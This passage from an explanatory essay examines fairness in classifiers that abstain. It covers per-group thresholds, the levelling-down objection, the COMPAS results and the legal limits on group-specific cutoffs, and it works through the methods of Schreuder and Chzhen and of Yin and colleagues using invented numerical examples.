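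Jones and colleagues compared accuracy and left open whether groups should also receive equal coverage. Coverage can differ widely between groups. In the example with groups A and B, the model decided 70% of cases in group A and 38% in group B, so group B had both a higher error rate and a larger share of cases left for a human to decide. On Waterbirds, with CLIP and species names, Sahoo and colleagues found that the group with the lowest coverage was 13 points below the overall figure of 80%.

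## Setting a separate abstention threshold for each group

When a model's confidence scores are lower for one group, a single threshold sends more of that group's cases to people. Giving each group its own threshold lets a designer set coverage or selective error separately for each group. The designer can equalize either one across groups this way, but usually can't equalize both without giving one group lower coverage or higher selective error than it could have had.

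In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and the model's confidence in each prediction is 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60. The confidences are calibrated in both groups, so in each group, 95% of the predictions made with 0.95 confidence are correct.

| Confidence | Cases, group A | Mistakes, group A | Cases, group B | Mistakes, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 35 | 300 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
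| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 | 1,000 | 215 |

At full coverage, the model is wrong about 11.5% of group A and 21.5% of group B. Its confidence scores are equally reliable in both groups, so the whole gap comes from group B having more hard cases.

Now suppose the designer wants to decide everyone in group A and bring group B's error down to the same 11.5%. The model keeps group B's 300 easiest cases and adds k cases from the next level until the error reaches the target:

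(15 + 0.2k) / (300 + k) = 0.115

The solution is k ≈ 229, so the model makes decisions for about 53% of group B. It has to pick those 229 people at random from the 400 at that level, because they all have the same confidence.

If the designer wants equal coverage of 70% instead, the threshold is 0.95 for group A and 0.80 for group B. The errors are then 5% and 13.6%. Here are these rules next to the simpler ones:

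| Rule | Coverage, A | Error, A | Coverage, B | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 11.5% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Threshold of 0.80 for everyone | 90% | 8.3% | 70% | 13.6% |
| Threshold of 0.95 for everyone | 70% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Equal error, deciding all of A | 100% | 11.5% | 53% | 11.5% |
| Equal coverage of 70% | 70% | 5% | 70% | 13.6% |

Equalising error requires a lower threshold for group A than for group B, so the model answers for people in group A at a confidence of 0.60 but abstains on people in group B at the same confidence. Equalising coverage requires a higher threshold for group A, so at 0.80 the model abstains on people in group A but answers for people in group B. Either way, the model treats two people with the same chance of a wrong answer differently because of their group.

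Separate thresholds can also lower accuracy. The equal-error rule produces about 176 mistakes on the 1,529 people it covers, while choosing the same number of people by confidence alone would produce about 156. Equal coverage doesn't lower accuracy here, but only because so many people share a confidence of 0.80. Researchers have worked out which group thresholds lose the least accuracy under constraints like these.

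Some methods let the designer choose coverage directly. Schreuder and Chzhen's, for example, allows a different abstention rate for each group. Setting an error rate is harder, because the designer must estimate it from held-out data with known labels. If those data included 100 people from group B, the estimate at 53% coverage would rest on 53 cases and have a standard error of more than four percentage points. Thresholds are therefore hardest to set for small groups. These groups may also need them most, since *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups disproportionately.

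### Why equal error and equal coverage conflict

Let e(c, g) be the lowest selective error that the model can reach in group g at coverage c, which it gets by abstaining on the cases it is least sure about. Suppose group B's error is higher at every coverage:

e(c, B) > e(c, A) for every c

If both groups have coverage c, group B's error is at least e(c, B). For the errors to match, group A's error must also be at least e(c, B), which is higher than e(c, A). The model must therefore do worse on group A than it could at that coverage, and someone could improve group A's results without changing group B's.

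In the example, at 70% coverage for both groups, the best possible result for group B is 95 mistakes on 700 people, or 13.6%. Group A has to match that error rate. Abstaining on 300 people in group A at random would give an error rate of only 11.5%, so the model has to abstain mainly on people it was almost certain about. It could abstain on 286 people at 0.95 and 14 at 0.60, or on 267 at 0.95 and 33 at 0.80. No combination uses fewer than 267 people at 0.95. The number of people in group A who get a wrong answer from the model rises from 35 to 95, and nothing changes for group B.

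With these three confidence levels, there is an exception when coverage is 30% or less. The model can then decide only cases with 0.95 confidence in both groups, so both have a 5% error rate. But at 30% coverage, it decides 300 cases in group A and abstains on 400 others with the same confidence. Group A could have 70% coverage at the same error rate, and holding it to 30% doesn't help group B.

A different confidence score might avoid some of this, because it could rank the same predictions differently. Sahoo and colleagues prove that a single threshold gives every group equal coverage, wherever the threshold is set, if and only if the score is statistically independent of the group. On the Waterbirds photographs, at a target coverage of 80%, they measured how far the least-covered group's coverage fell below overall coverage. The gap was 13.3 to 22.0 points, depending on the model, when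 confidence was the difference between the two labels' scores. Using the winning label's score alone reduced the gap to 4.0 to 6.2 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

A designer who reports a smaller coverage gap should be able to show that it doesn't just come from choosing worse when to abstain, because random noise also equalises coverage. If a program abstains at random, every group has the same coverage on average, but the program is no more likely to abstain on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the winning label's score with mixtures of the original score and random numbers in varying proportions. On Waterbirds, the winning label's score did better than the mixtures. With bird species names as the text descriptions, its error was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than noise would give for the same shortfall. On NICO++, their second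 set of photographs, one of the mixtures did better than the winning label's score when the model was OpenAI's CLIP.

### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to methods that close a gap by making the better-served group worse off, which they call levelling down. In their cancer screening example, a designer can equalise the detection rates of a system that finds a larger share of cancers in one group by missing more cancers in that group, but this helps nobody in the other group. Abstaining on group A's easy cases is the same kind of change.

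The objection comes from a philosophical debate about whether equality is good in itself. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) imagines destroying the eyes of sighted people without helping any blind person. If inequality is bad in itself, this would be an improvement in one respect, because everyone would be equal. Critics find that conclusion absurd and infer that equality has value only when it benefits someone.

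Parfit notes that critics have to show more than that levelling down would be wrong. Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so they can agree that blinding people would be terrible overall and still hold that the result is better in one way. To refute them, a critic has to show that it is not better in any way.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that critics can't show this. He thinks the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He rejects the Slogan because it conflicts with other convictions, such as that it is in one way bad for wicked people to fare better than good ones, even if changing this would benefit no one. Without the Slogan, an egalitarian can say that undeserved inequality is unfair and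 that removing it reduces unfairness. Temkin accepts that, on this view, a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are.

Another reply is to give up the claim that inequality is bad in itself. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, object to inequality only when someone has treated people unjustly, for instance by denying some of them a fair share. They needn't see anything good in a disaster that leaves everyone equally badly off. Their view suits algorithms fairly well, because a designer chooses the thresholds and so is responsible for who gets the errors. But they still have to explain why a fair share means an equal error rate. People in group A could object that the designer owed everyone the most accurate answer available.

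Equality can also have good effects. Parfit mentions that inequality can cause conflict or damage the self-respect of the worst off. A screening programme known to work badly for one group might lose that group's trust, and in that case even levelling down could do some good. That would have to be tested, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that fair machine learning researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down.

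These replies make it harder to say that equality never matters in itself. They do little to support the rule that abstains on 286 easy cases, because Parfit's and Temkin's egalitarians can both think that rule wrong overall. A defender of the rule would have to argue that equality between the groups is worth 60 extra wrong answers in group A.

Levelling down also differs from a trade in which one group loses and the other gains. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates avoidable levelling down from losses forced by limited resources. Suppose a hospital has time to review 400 of the 2,000 cases. With a threshold of 0.80 for everyone, it reviews 100 from group A and 300 from group B. If it uses all 400 reviews on group B instead, the model makes 40 more mistakes in group A and 20 fewer in group B. The error rates are then 11.5% and 12.5%, which closes most of the gap.

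Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, could accept that trade without valuing equality. They would move the reviews if preventing a mistake in group B counted for more than twice as much as preventing one in group A. But they would never abstain on group A's easy cases just to match the error rates, because that benefits no one in group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum standards that every group must meet instead of requiring equal rates. In the example, a hospital could require at least 60% coverage and at most 12.5% error in each group. Group B can only just meet both limits, and group A can keep its 90% coverage and 8.3% error. If the hospital required 70% coverage and 10% error, no threshold would work for group B, because its lowest error at 70% coverage is 13.6%. The hospital would then need a model that is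 better at group B's cases.

A designer can also require outcomes to be equal and to reach a minimum level in each group (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024, *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*). *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a separate baseline for each group makes levelling down impossible. It may also prevent the groups from reaching equality. If the baseline is a threshold of 0.80 for everyone, group B can match group A's 8.3% error only by cutting its coverage from 70% to 39%, which a baseline that protects coverage would rule out.

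Something similar happened outside abstention when Meta changed how it delivers advertisements, after a discrimination settlement set targets for showing them evenly to different groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the differences between groups but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The targets didn't require the total number of views to stay the same. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends reporting average performance and each group's performance alongside any gap, which makes such losses visible. For a selective classifier, that means reporting each group's coverage as well as its error.

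### Equalising several error measures at once

Selective error combines false positives and false negatives. Canetti and colleagues studied four measures separately: precision, the share of negative predictions that are correct, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. They asked which of these a designer can equalise across groups by choosing how to turn calibrated scores into decisions.

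Even when scores are calibrated, so that 0.7 means the same thing in every group, a single cutoff can produce flags that are more reliable for one group than another. Precision in a group equals the average score of the people flagged there, and the cutoff discards the differences between those scores. Suppose the model flags everyone above 0.5. If most flagged people in one group have scores near 0.9 and most in the other have scores near 0.6, a flag is much more reliable in the first group.

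Canetti and colleagues proved how much each type of rule can achieve:

| Rule | What it can equalise |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone, no abstention | In general, precision only if it flags no one below the highest possible score |
| One cutoff per group, no abstention | Precision or the reliability of negative predictions, but in general not both |
| Two cutoffs per group, abstaining between them | Both precision and the reliability of negative predictions |
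| Abstaining until the groups' scores have the same distribution, then one cutoff | All four measures, among decided cases |

The results for separate cutoffs assume that the same set of scores occurs in every group. Without some such condition, it may be impossible to equalize precision. For example, if everyone in a group gets a score equal to that group's base rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but precision in each group is just the base rate. No rule based on those scores can make precision equal between groups with different base rates, unless it never flags anyone in one of them.

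With two cutoffs per group, the model predicts yes above the upper one, predicts no below the lower one, and abstains in between. Raising the upper cutoff increases precision and lowering the lower one makes negative predictions more reliable, so the designer can tune the two measures almost independently. If the cutoffs cross in some group, the proof moves them together, which improves at least one of that group's measures. It then adjusts the other groups to match. A lottery may be needed to decide the predictions for people exactly at a cutoff.

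Setting a separate threshold for each group still means abstaining on the uncertain cases in the middle, as ordinary abstention does, but it can treat the disadvantaged group more strictly. Canetti and colleagues illustrate this with creditworthiness. The better-off group has more people with high scores, so its approved applicants are more reliable on average. To equalize precision, the lender has to approve more low-scoring people from that group than from the poorer one, so the poorer group needs a higher score for approval.

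Equalising all four measures requires a different pattern of abstention. Write P(s, g) for the share of group g with score s, and P\*(s) for a target distribution that every group should end up with. For each person in group g with score s, the model abstains with probability:

1 − K(g) × P\*(s) / P(s, g)

Here K(g) is the smallest value of P(s, g) / P\*(s) over all scores in the target, and it equals the coverage of group g. The model abstains most at scores that are more common in the group than in the target. The target can be almost any distribution over scores that occur in every group.

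The same arithmetic works for the three confidence levels in the example. Matching the confidences equalises selective error, though equalising all four measures would require matching the scores themselves. Three natural targets are group B's distribution, group A's distribution, and the smaller of the two shares at each level, scaled up to add to one:

| Where the model abstains | Coverage, A | Coverage, B | Error in both groups |
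|---|---|---|---|
| Only in group A | 33% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Only in group B | 100% | 43% | 11.5% |
| Equally often in both | 60% | 60% | 15.8% |

Abstaining only in group A is pure levelling down. The model abstains on 600 of the 700 people in that group it was most certain about, the group's error nearly doubles, and nobody in group B gets a different answer. Abstaining only in group B avoids this but lowers coverage there to 43%, from 53% when the model simply abstained on its least certain cases. Matching the whole distribution lowers group B's coverage by another ten percentage points.

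Abstaining equally often in both groups gives them equal error and equal coverage. But the model abstains on 400 people in group A with confidence 0.95 and on none of the group's harder cases, so group A's error is higher than it was with no abstention. Group B's error falls from 21.5% to 15.8%, but it could have fallen to 12.5% at the same coverage if the model had abstained on the group's least certain cases.

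### The COMPAS results

Canetti and colleagues tested these rules on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its scores run from 1 to 10 and are roughly calibrated by race. The data, from Broward County, Florida, covered 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants and included whether each reoffended within two years.

Using two cutoffs per race, the team made precision and the reliability of negative predictions roughly equal across races while abstaining on fewer than 20% of defendants. The rule was much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones, as in the credit example.

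Equalising all four measures took more abstentions. When the model abstained only on Black defendants, it did so for roughly 60% of them, or about 36% of all cases. When it abstained only on white defendants, it did so for 67% of them, or about a quarter of all cases. Abstaining equally often in both groups also left about a quarter of all cases undecided. All three versions abstained more at the extremes of the scale, where the tool was relatively confident, while the two-cutoff rule abstained only in the middle.

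This result is awkward for a court. Cases usually go to a judge mainly because the tool's prediction is uncertain, but here many defendants would go to a judge because too many people of their race shared their score. Canetti and colleagues note that abstention can itself do harm, for example if a defendant stays in jail while waiting for another hearing.

The equality also depends on how one counts abstentions. An error rate among decided cases can rise even though the model makes no new mistakes, as with the missed effusions in the X-ray example. Dividing by everyone with the same true label, abstentions included, avoids this but treats every abstention as a correct answer. Canetti and colleagues used only decided cases and acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement.

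### Using group membership when making a decision

Applying a separate threshold requires information about each person's group at the moment of decision. Canetti and colleagues' rules also require it, because their cutoffs or abstention probabilities differ between groups for the same score. This information can be missing or wrong, as when a hospital record omits ethnicity or lists it incorrectly. Using it also creates a legal difficulty in the United States.

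American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which usually means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) cites the case for the principle that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that prohibiting only disparate treatment is inadequate for AI systems, which can produce biased predictions by learning from past discrimination.

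The two ideas conflict when a designer chooses thresholds. A threshold of 0.80 for everyone is neutral on its face, but it leaves group B with a higher error rate and more abstentions, which might support a claim of disparate impact. Separate thresholds can fix one of those differences, but only by treating individuals differently because of their group.

Congress has banned one version of separate thresholds for each group in employment. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (quoted in Bent, 2020, *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*). In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court applied this ban to a city that had separated its civil service exam scores by race and sex.

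An employer would be unwise to assume that the ban doesn't cover confidence thresholds. A threshold isn't obviously a cutoff score in this sense, because it determines who gets a human decision and not who passes. But the ban also covers altering test results in other ways, which might include setting a different threshold for each group. Suppose a hiring model uses the equal-error rule from the example and automatically rejects an applicant from group A at a confidence of 0.60, but sends an applicant from group B at the same confidence to a recruiter. The rejected applicant could argue that a person would have read their application if they had belonged to group B.

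Legal scholars disagree about how far the problem extends. Some, including Bent, have defended race-aware algorithms under the Supreme Court's affirmative action doctrine. Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that this approach wrongly assumes every use of race counts as discrimination and must meet the doctrine's heavy burden of justification. Kim argues that a designer can take race into account in some of the choices involved in building a model without discriminating against anyone. Separate thresholds are hard to defend with this argument, though, because they directly change how an individual is treated according to group.

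According to Starr (2023), many fields of health care use diagnostic algorithms that explicitly include race, and some of these make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. Starr says this seems to conflict with antidiscrimination statutes, but courts and lawyers have largely ignored or even accepted it. A hospital therefore can't assume that group thresholds are lawful just because the use of race in medical algorithms is common.

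One way to reduce the legal risk is to use group data only while building the system. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) proposes this for hiring, and argues that giving the model access to race during training but not when it assesses applicants would reduce bias and still comply with Title VII. A designer could choose the abstention threshold in a similar way, by testing several group-blind thresholds on held-out data and picking one with acceptable results for every group. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 for everyone makes the error 5% in both groups without asking anyone which group they belong to, but people then have to decide 70% of the cases in group B and 30% in group A.

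## Optimising accuracy under fixed limits on abstention and disparity

A designer can state the requirements as limits, such as abstaining on at most 10% of each group, and have an algorithm find the most accurate rule that meets them. This avoids choosing thresholds by trial and error, which is especially difficult with several requirements. Schreuder and Chzhen use this approach with constraints on coverage and positive rates. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on each group's selective error, called the no-harm constraint. Both methods adjust the output of a classifier that has already been trained.

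### Equal positive rates at a fixed coverage

In Schreuder and Chzhen's method, the designer chooses a coverage α for each group g, and the algorithm solves this problem:

minimise P( Ŷ ≠ Y | decided )

subject to, for every group g:

P( decided | G = g ) = α_g

P( Ŷ = 1 | G = g, decided ) = P( Ŷ = 1 | decided )

The last line requires demographic parity among the decided cases. Schreuder and Chzhen fix coverage instead of penalising each abstention because nobody can tell in advance how many abstentions a given penalty will produce. A bank whose staff can review 20% of applications can set coverage to 80%.

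Suppose first that the bank has also chosen the positive rate, r. In group g, the model must then approve a share r × α_g of applicants and refuse a share (1 − r) × α_g. If R is the correct probability that an applicant will repay, an approval is wrong with probability 1 − R and a refusal is wrong with probability R. The model therefore makes the fewest mistakes if it approves the applicants with the highest R, refuses those with the lowest and abstains on those in between. The last step is to find the r that gives the lowest total error.

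Schreuder and Chzhen prove that the best rule has this form, provided the scores have no ties:

abstain if |R − t_g| ≤ w_g; otherwise approve if R > t_g and refuse if R < t_g

So the model abstains on a strip of scores 2w_g wide, centred on t_g. Without the parity constraint, the centre would be ½ in every group. Parity moves the centres apart, and each strip must then be wide enough to give its group the chosen coverage. The formula implies that the centres still average ½ when weighted by each group's number of decided cases, so one group's centre can rise only if another's falls.

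In an invented example, two equally large groups apply for loans. The scores are correct probabilities of repayment, spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The two score distributions mirror each other around 0.5, so the groups' selective errors are equal under every rule in the table.

| Rule | Strip or cutoff, A | Strip or cutoff, B | Approved among decided, A | Approved among decided, B | Selective error |
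|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.75% |
| No abstention, with parity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Abstain on 6.25%, with parity | 0.575–0.625 | 0.375–0.425 | 50% | 50% | 28.75% |
| Abstain on 20%, with parity | 0.52–0.68 | 0.32–0.48 | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| Abstain on 20%, without parity | 0.42–0.58 | 0.42–0.58 | 65.6% | 34.4% | 24.4% |

Enforcing parity alone raises the error by 1.25 points, and abstaining on 6.25% of applicants brings it back to its original level. This is the method's main attraction. Schreuder and Chzhen describe abstention as a way to bypass the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

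But the comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because abstention improves the accuracy of almost any reasonable classifier. Among rules that abstain on 20% of applications, requiring parity still lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. The trade-off remains, and the bank has compensated for it by paying staff to review the difficult applications.

### Equal positive rates are not equal errors

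The method does not limit the difference in error rates between groups. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 in group A but only from 0.3 to 0.7 in group B, so that B's applicants are harder to tell apart. At 80% coverage, the best rule approves half of the decided applicants in each group, as required, but its error rate among them is 20% in group A and 38% in group B.

Groups with the same overall error rate can still differ in the kinds of error they experience. In the example from the table, with parity and 20% abstention, 84% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 64% in group B. Among applicants who would repay and whose cases the model decides, it refuses 30% in group A and 20% in group B. With a single cutoff and no abstention, those refusal rates were 22% and 39%, so parity has moved the higher rate of wrongful refusals from group B to group A.

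The rule also requires each applicant's group as an input. At a score of 0.50, it refuses an applicant in group A but approves one in group B, which raises the same legal difficulties as other group-specific thresholds.

### Finding the strips without labels

The designer can calculate the strips from two numbers per group, which work like prices. One is attached to the coverage constraint and the other to the parity constraint. The procedure is:

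1. Take any trained model that gives scores.
2. Collect new cases from each group. Their true labels aren't needed.
3. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the scores to break ties.
4. Solve a linear programme to find the two numbers for each group.
5. Use the resulting strips on new cases.

A linear programme is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. This problem can be written as one because each person in the sample contributes the largest of zero and two linear expressions in the unknowns. Its constraints are also sparse (most of their coefficients are zero), so standard software can solve it efficiently.

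Labels are unnecessary because coverage and positive rates depend only on people's scores, not on whether they would repay. To approve half of the decided applicants at 80% coverage, the bank refuses the 40% of applicants with the lowest scores in each group and approves the 40% with the highest. It can find those percentiles without waiting years to see who repays. Collecting extra cases from a small group is also much easier when nobody has to label them.

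Meeting the constraints doesn't show that a model is good, because even randomly generated scores would satisfy both. Accordingly, of Schreuder and Chzhen's bounds on error, coverage and parity, only the error bound depends on how accurate the original scores are.

For coverage, they prove that each group ends up within this distance of its target, with probability at least 1 − f:

√( ln(8K / f) / n ) + 2 / n

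K is the number of groups and n is the number of unlabelled cases from the group. The bound for parity is looser because it multiplies a similar expression by 6 and divides by the coverage, once for the group and once for the whole sample. The table gives both bounds for two groups at 90% coverage, with f = 0.05.

| Unlabelled cases per group | Coverage within | Positive rate within this distance of the overall rate |
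|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 points | 98 points |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 30 points |
| 100,000 | 0.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 3 points |

With 1,000 cases per group, the parity bound is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. But the bounds are worst-case, and typical deviations should be far smaller. With 10,000 cases, ordinary sampling error in a positive rate is about half a percentage point.

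The experiments therefore matter more than the bounds for anyone with a dataset of ordinary size. Schreuder and Chzhen tested abstention rates from 1% to 20% on two standard datasets. In Adult, the model predicts from American census records who earns more than $50,000 a year. In German credit, it classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The method enforced both constraints in practice, and moderate abstention was enough to recover the accuracy of a classifier without a parity constraint. At 1% abstention, the model can abstain on only about ten applicants in German credit, so nearly all of the change in positive rates has to come from moving the groups' cutoffs.

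The method also relies on human reviewers to handle the remaining cases fairly. Suppose the model decides 80% of each group and approves half of those applicants, and reviewers then approve 70% of the remaining applicants in group A and 30% in group B. The final approval rates are 54% and 46%. If coverage is equal, the final gap can't exceed the share of cases left to reviewers, so low abstention limits the disparity that biased reviewers can cause.

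### Adding a limit on each group's error

Yin and colleagues' method also controls errors. The designer sets three kinds of limit:

- The disparity between any two groups must be at most ε.
- The model may abstain on at most a share δ_g of group g.
- Selective error in group g must be at most e_g, the original classifier's error rate in that group at full coverage.

The designer can tighten or loosen the no-harm constraint by a chosen percentage, and can measure disparity by demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. Within the limits on abstention, disparity and harm, the algorithm minimises the number of wrong decisions.

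Yin and colleagues measure disparity over everyone, including people the model abstains on. If a classifier approves 30% of a group and abstains on a tenth of the group, all of whom it would have refused, the group's positive rate stays at 30%. Schreuder and Chzhen would divide by only the decided cases and get 33%. Yin and colleagues argue that the applicants are still in the system and that abstaining on people who would have been refused shouldn't change the acceptance rate. But under their measure, abstaining on someone the classifier would have approved lowers the group's positive rate, just as refusing them would.

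The first of the algorithm's two stages solves an integer programme to determine, for every training case, whether to abstain and whether to keep or reverse the original prediction. An integer programme is like a linear one, except that the unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Solving this programme took 5 to 37 seconds on average, depending on the dataset and the measure of disparity.

Yin and colleagues let the model reverse some of the classifier's predictions because abstention alone often can't reduce the gap between groups enough. In their example, the classifier accepts 30% of one group and 70% of the other, the model may abstain on 10% of each, and the acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 points. Abstaining on accepted people lowers the higher rate only to 60%. If the model also switches another 20% of that group from accepted to rejected, the rates become 30% and 40%.

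The programme uses only each person's group, true label and original prediction, so it can't distinguish between people who match on all three. For each such set of people, Yin and colleagues keep the programme's numbers of abstentions and reversals but use the original classifier's scores to decide who gets them. The people with the lowest scores get abstentions, those with the next lowest have their predictions reversed, and the rest keep their predictions.

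The integer programme can't run on new cases because it needs their true labels. The second stage trains two neural networks to imitate its choices. Both use a person's features and the original classifier's output, one to predict when to abstain and the other to predict when to reverse the classifier's prediction.

### When the limits can be met

Some combinations of limits are impossible. Let q_g be the share of group g that is truly qualified, and let A be the group with the larger share. For two groups and equal positive rates, with the no-harm constraint at its standard setting, Yin and colleagues prove that a solution exists exactly when:

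δ_A ≥ 1 − ( 1 + ε + e_B − (q_A − q_B) ) / ( 1 − e_A )

In an example with two groups of 1,000 people each, 600 people are qualified in group A and 300 in group B. The original classifier misclassifies 10% of each group, and the groups' positive rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

In group B, the model can approve at most 400 people: all 300 who are qualified, plus 100 by mistake, which uses up its allowance of errors. It can therefore approve at most 450 in group A. Wrongly refusing 100 of the 600 qualified people there would still leave 500 approvals. But if the model abstains on 56 of the 600, it decides 944 cases and may get 94 wrong, so it can refuse 94 more qualified people and bring approvals down to 450. The formula gives the same answer, an abstention limit of at least 5.6%. If the permitted gap were 10 points, no abstention would be necessary.

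The problem gets harder as the original classifier becomes more accurate. If that classifier made no mistakes, the no-harm constraint would not allow the model to make any, and the model would have to abstain on 250 qualified people in group A. When base rates differ between groups, positive rates differ even if every prediction is correct, and the model can close that gap only by making errors or abstaining.

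Yin and colleagues also show that abstaining on unqualified people is never necessary for equal positive rates or equal opportunity. The programme has the true labels, so it can refuse unqualified people instead. All the abstentions can therefore fall on qualified people. For equal positive rates, abstentions are required only in the group with more qualified people.

To address this, a designer can limit how much abstention differs between groups among people with the same true label. Yin and colleagues prove that this can't reduce the total number of errors and may increase it. They give conditions that are sufficient for a solution. In the example, these allow the necessary 5.6% abstention in group A if the designer tolerates a difference of at least 9.3 points between the abstention rates of qualified people in the two groups. (Group B's own abstention limit must also be low enough.)

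For equal opportunity and equalised odds, Yin and colleagues prove that a solution always exists, even with no abstention. However, the programme can reach it by reversing every wrong prediction. This gives a perfect classifier with no disparity in error rates, but nobody could reproduce it without the labels. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose also requiring at least as many errors in each group as the best classifier would make. For equal opportunity, they give a condition that guarantees a solution under this requirement. In the example, allowing abstention on 53% of group A and 21% of group B would be enough, though lower limits might also work.

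### Results on training data and new data

Yin and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and the Law data on students dropping out of law school. The groups were men and women in Adult, and Black and white people in the other two. The original classifiers were small neural networks.

| Dataset | Training cases | Test cases | Original accuracy, test | Gap in positive rates, test | Gap in true positive rates, test |
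|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 37,969 | 9,888 | 89.1% | 61 points | 20 points |
| COMPAS | 8,467 | 2,206 | 70.3% | 19 points | 22 points |
| Law | 12,928 | 3,368 | 81.2% | 13 points | 9 points |

Yin and colleagues compared their method with two that build fairness into training. One is the sufficiency method of *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*. The other, by Madras and colleagues, adds penalties for abstention and unfairness to the training objective, which makes it hard to achieve a particular abstention rate. Yin and colleagues report that their method generally reduced disparity the most without losing much accuracy. On Adult, accuracy in the worst-affected group fell by tens of points in some of these comparisons.

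The main comparison chart in the published version of *Fair Classifiers that Abstain Without Harm* appears to show training results, since its axes match those of the appendix's training-data charts and not those of its test-data charts. An earlier version of the paper labelled the corresponding chart as test data, and that chart also favoured the new method.

The Adult results for equal opportunity show how much outcomes differ between the integer programme and new cases. They cover abstention limits of up to 30% and disparity limits of up to 5 points. The ranges are approximate, and a negative number means the gap widened.

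| Change from the original classifier | Integer programme, training data | Neural networks, training data | Neural networks, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, better-served group | +1.2 points | +0.2 to +0.5 | +0.6 to +0.9 |
| Accuracy, other group | +9.8 points | +1.5 to +3.5 | 0 to +2 |
| Reduction in the gap in true positive rates | 1 to 5 points | −2 to 4 | 4 to 18 |

The original classifier's training accuracy was 98.8% in one group and 90.3% in the other. Gains of 1.2 and 9.8 points bring both almost exactly to 100%, so the integer programme was nearly reproducing the true labels. Yin and colleagues explain that accuracy was already close to its optimum. But to match those labels, the networks also had to learn which of the original predictions were wrong, using much the same information the original classifier had when it made them, so it isn't surprising that most of the gain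 disappeared.

The networks matched the programme's abstentions on 80% to 96% of training cases, and its reversals on 76% to 98%. The abstention figures are less impressive than they look, because if the programme abstained on 10% of cases, a network that never abstained would match it on the other 90%. On COMPAS, with a 10% limit, the network matched the programme's abstentions on about 90% of cases for two of the three measures of disparity.

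On the Adult test data, some settings reduced the gap substantially, but others reduced it by only about 4 points, from 20 to around 16, even though every setting limited it to 5 points or less. The disparity limit therefore held for the programme's choices on the training data but not for the networks' decisions about new people.

The no-harm constraint can fail in the same way. For equal positive rates on COMPAS, some settings lowered test accuracy among decided cases by about 6 points in one racial group and 7 in the other. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not strictly satisfy the constraint and mention slight falls in accuracy, but 7 points is more than a slight fall from a starting accuracy of 66% or 74%.

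### What "no harm" leaves out

Even when the constraint holds exactly, it covers only the cases the model decides. Suppose the original classifier is wrong about 100 people in a group of 1,000. The model now abstains on 100 people chosen at random from the group, about ten of whom it would have got wrong. It makes 90 mistakes in 900 decisions, so its selective error is still 10% and it satisfies the constraint. If the people who handle the other 100 cases are wrong about 30 of them, the group ends up with 120 mistakes instead of 100.

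The constraint also treats all mistakes alike. In the feasibility example, the original classifier might have wrongly refused 50 qualified people in group A and wrongly approved 50 unqualified ones. At the lowest workable abstention limit, the adjusted model refuses 94 qualified people and abstains on another 56, while its error rate remains 10%. The number of qualified people in group A who aren't approved triples, from 50 to 150. This harms people who want a loan, and the 100 mistaken approvals in group B may also harm borrowers who can't repay.

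Abstention can hide this harm completely. If the designer raises group A's abstention limit to 25%, the programme can abstain on 250 of the group's 600 qualified people and decide correctly for everyone else in both groups. The approval rates are then 35% and 30%, within the 5-point limit, and selective error is zero. Whether this is good for group A depends entirely on what happens to those 250 people.

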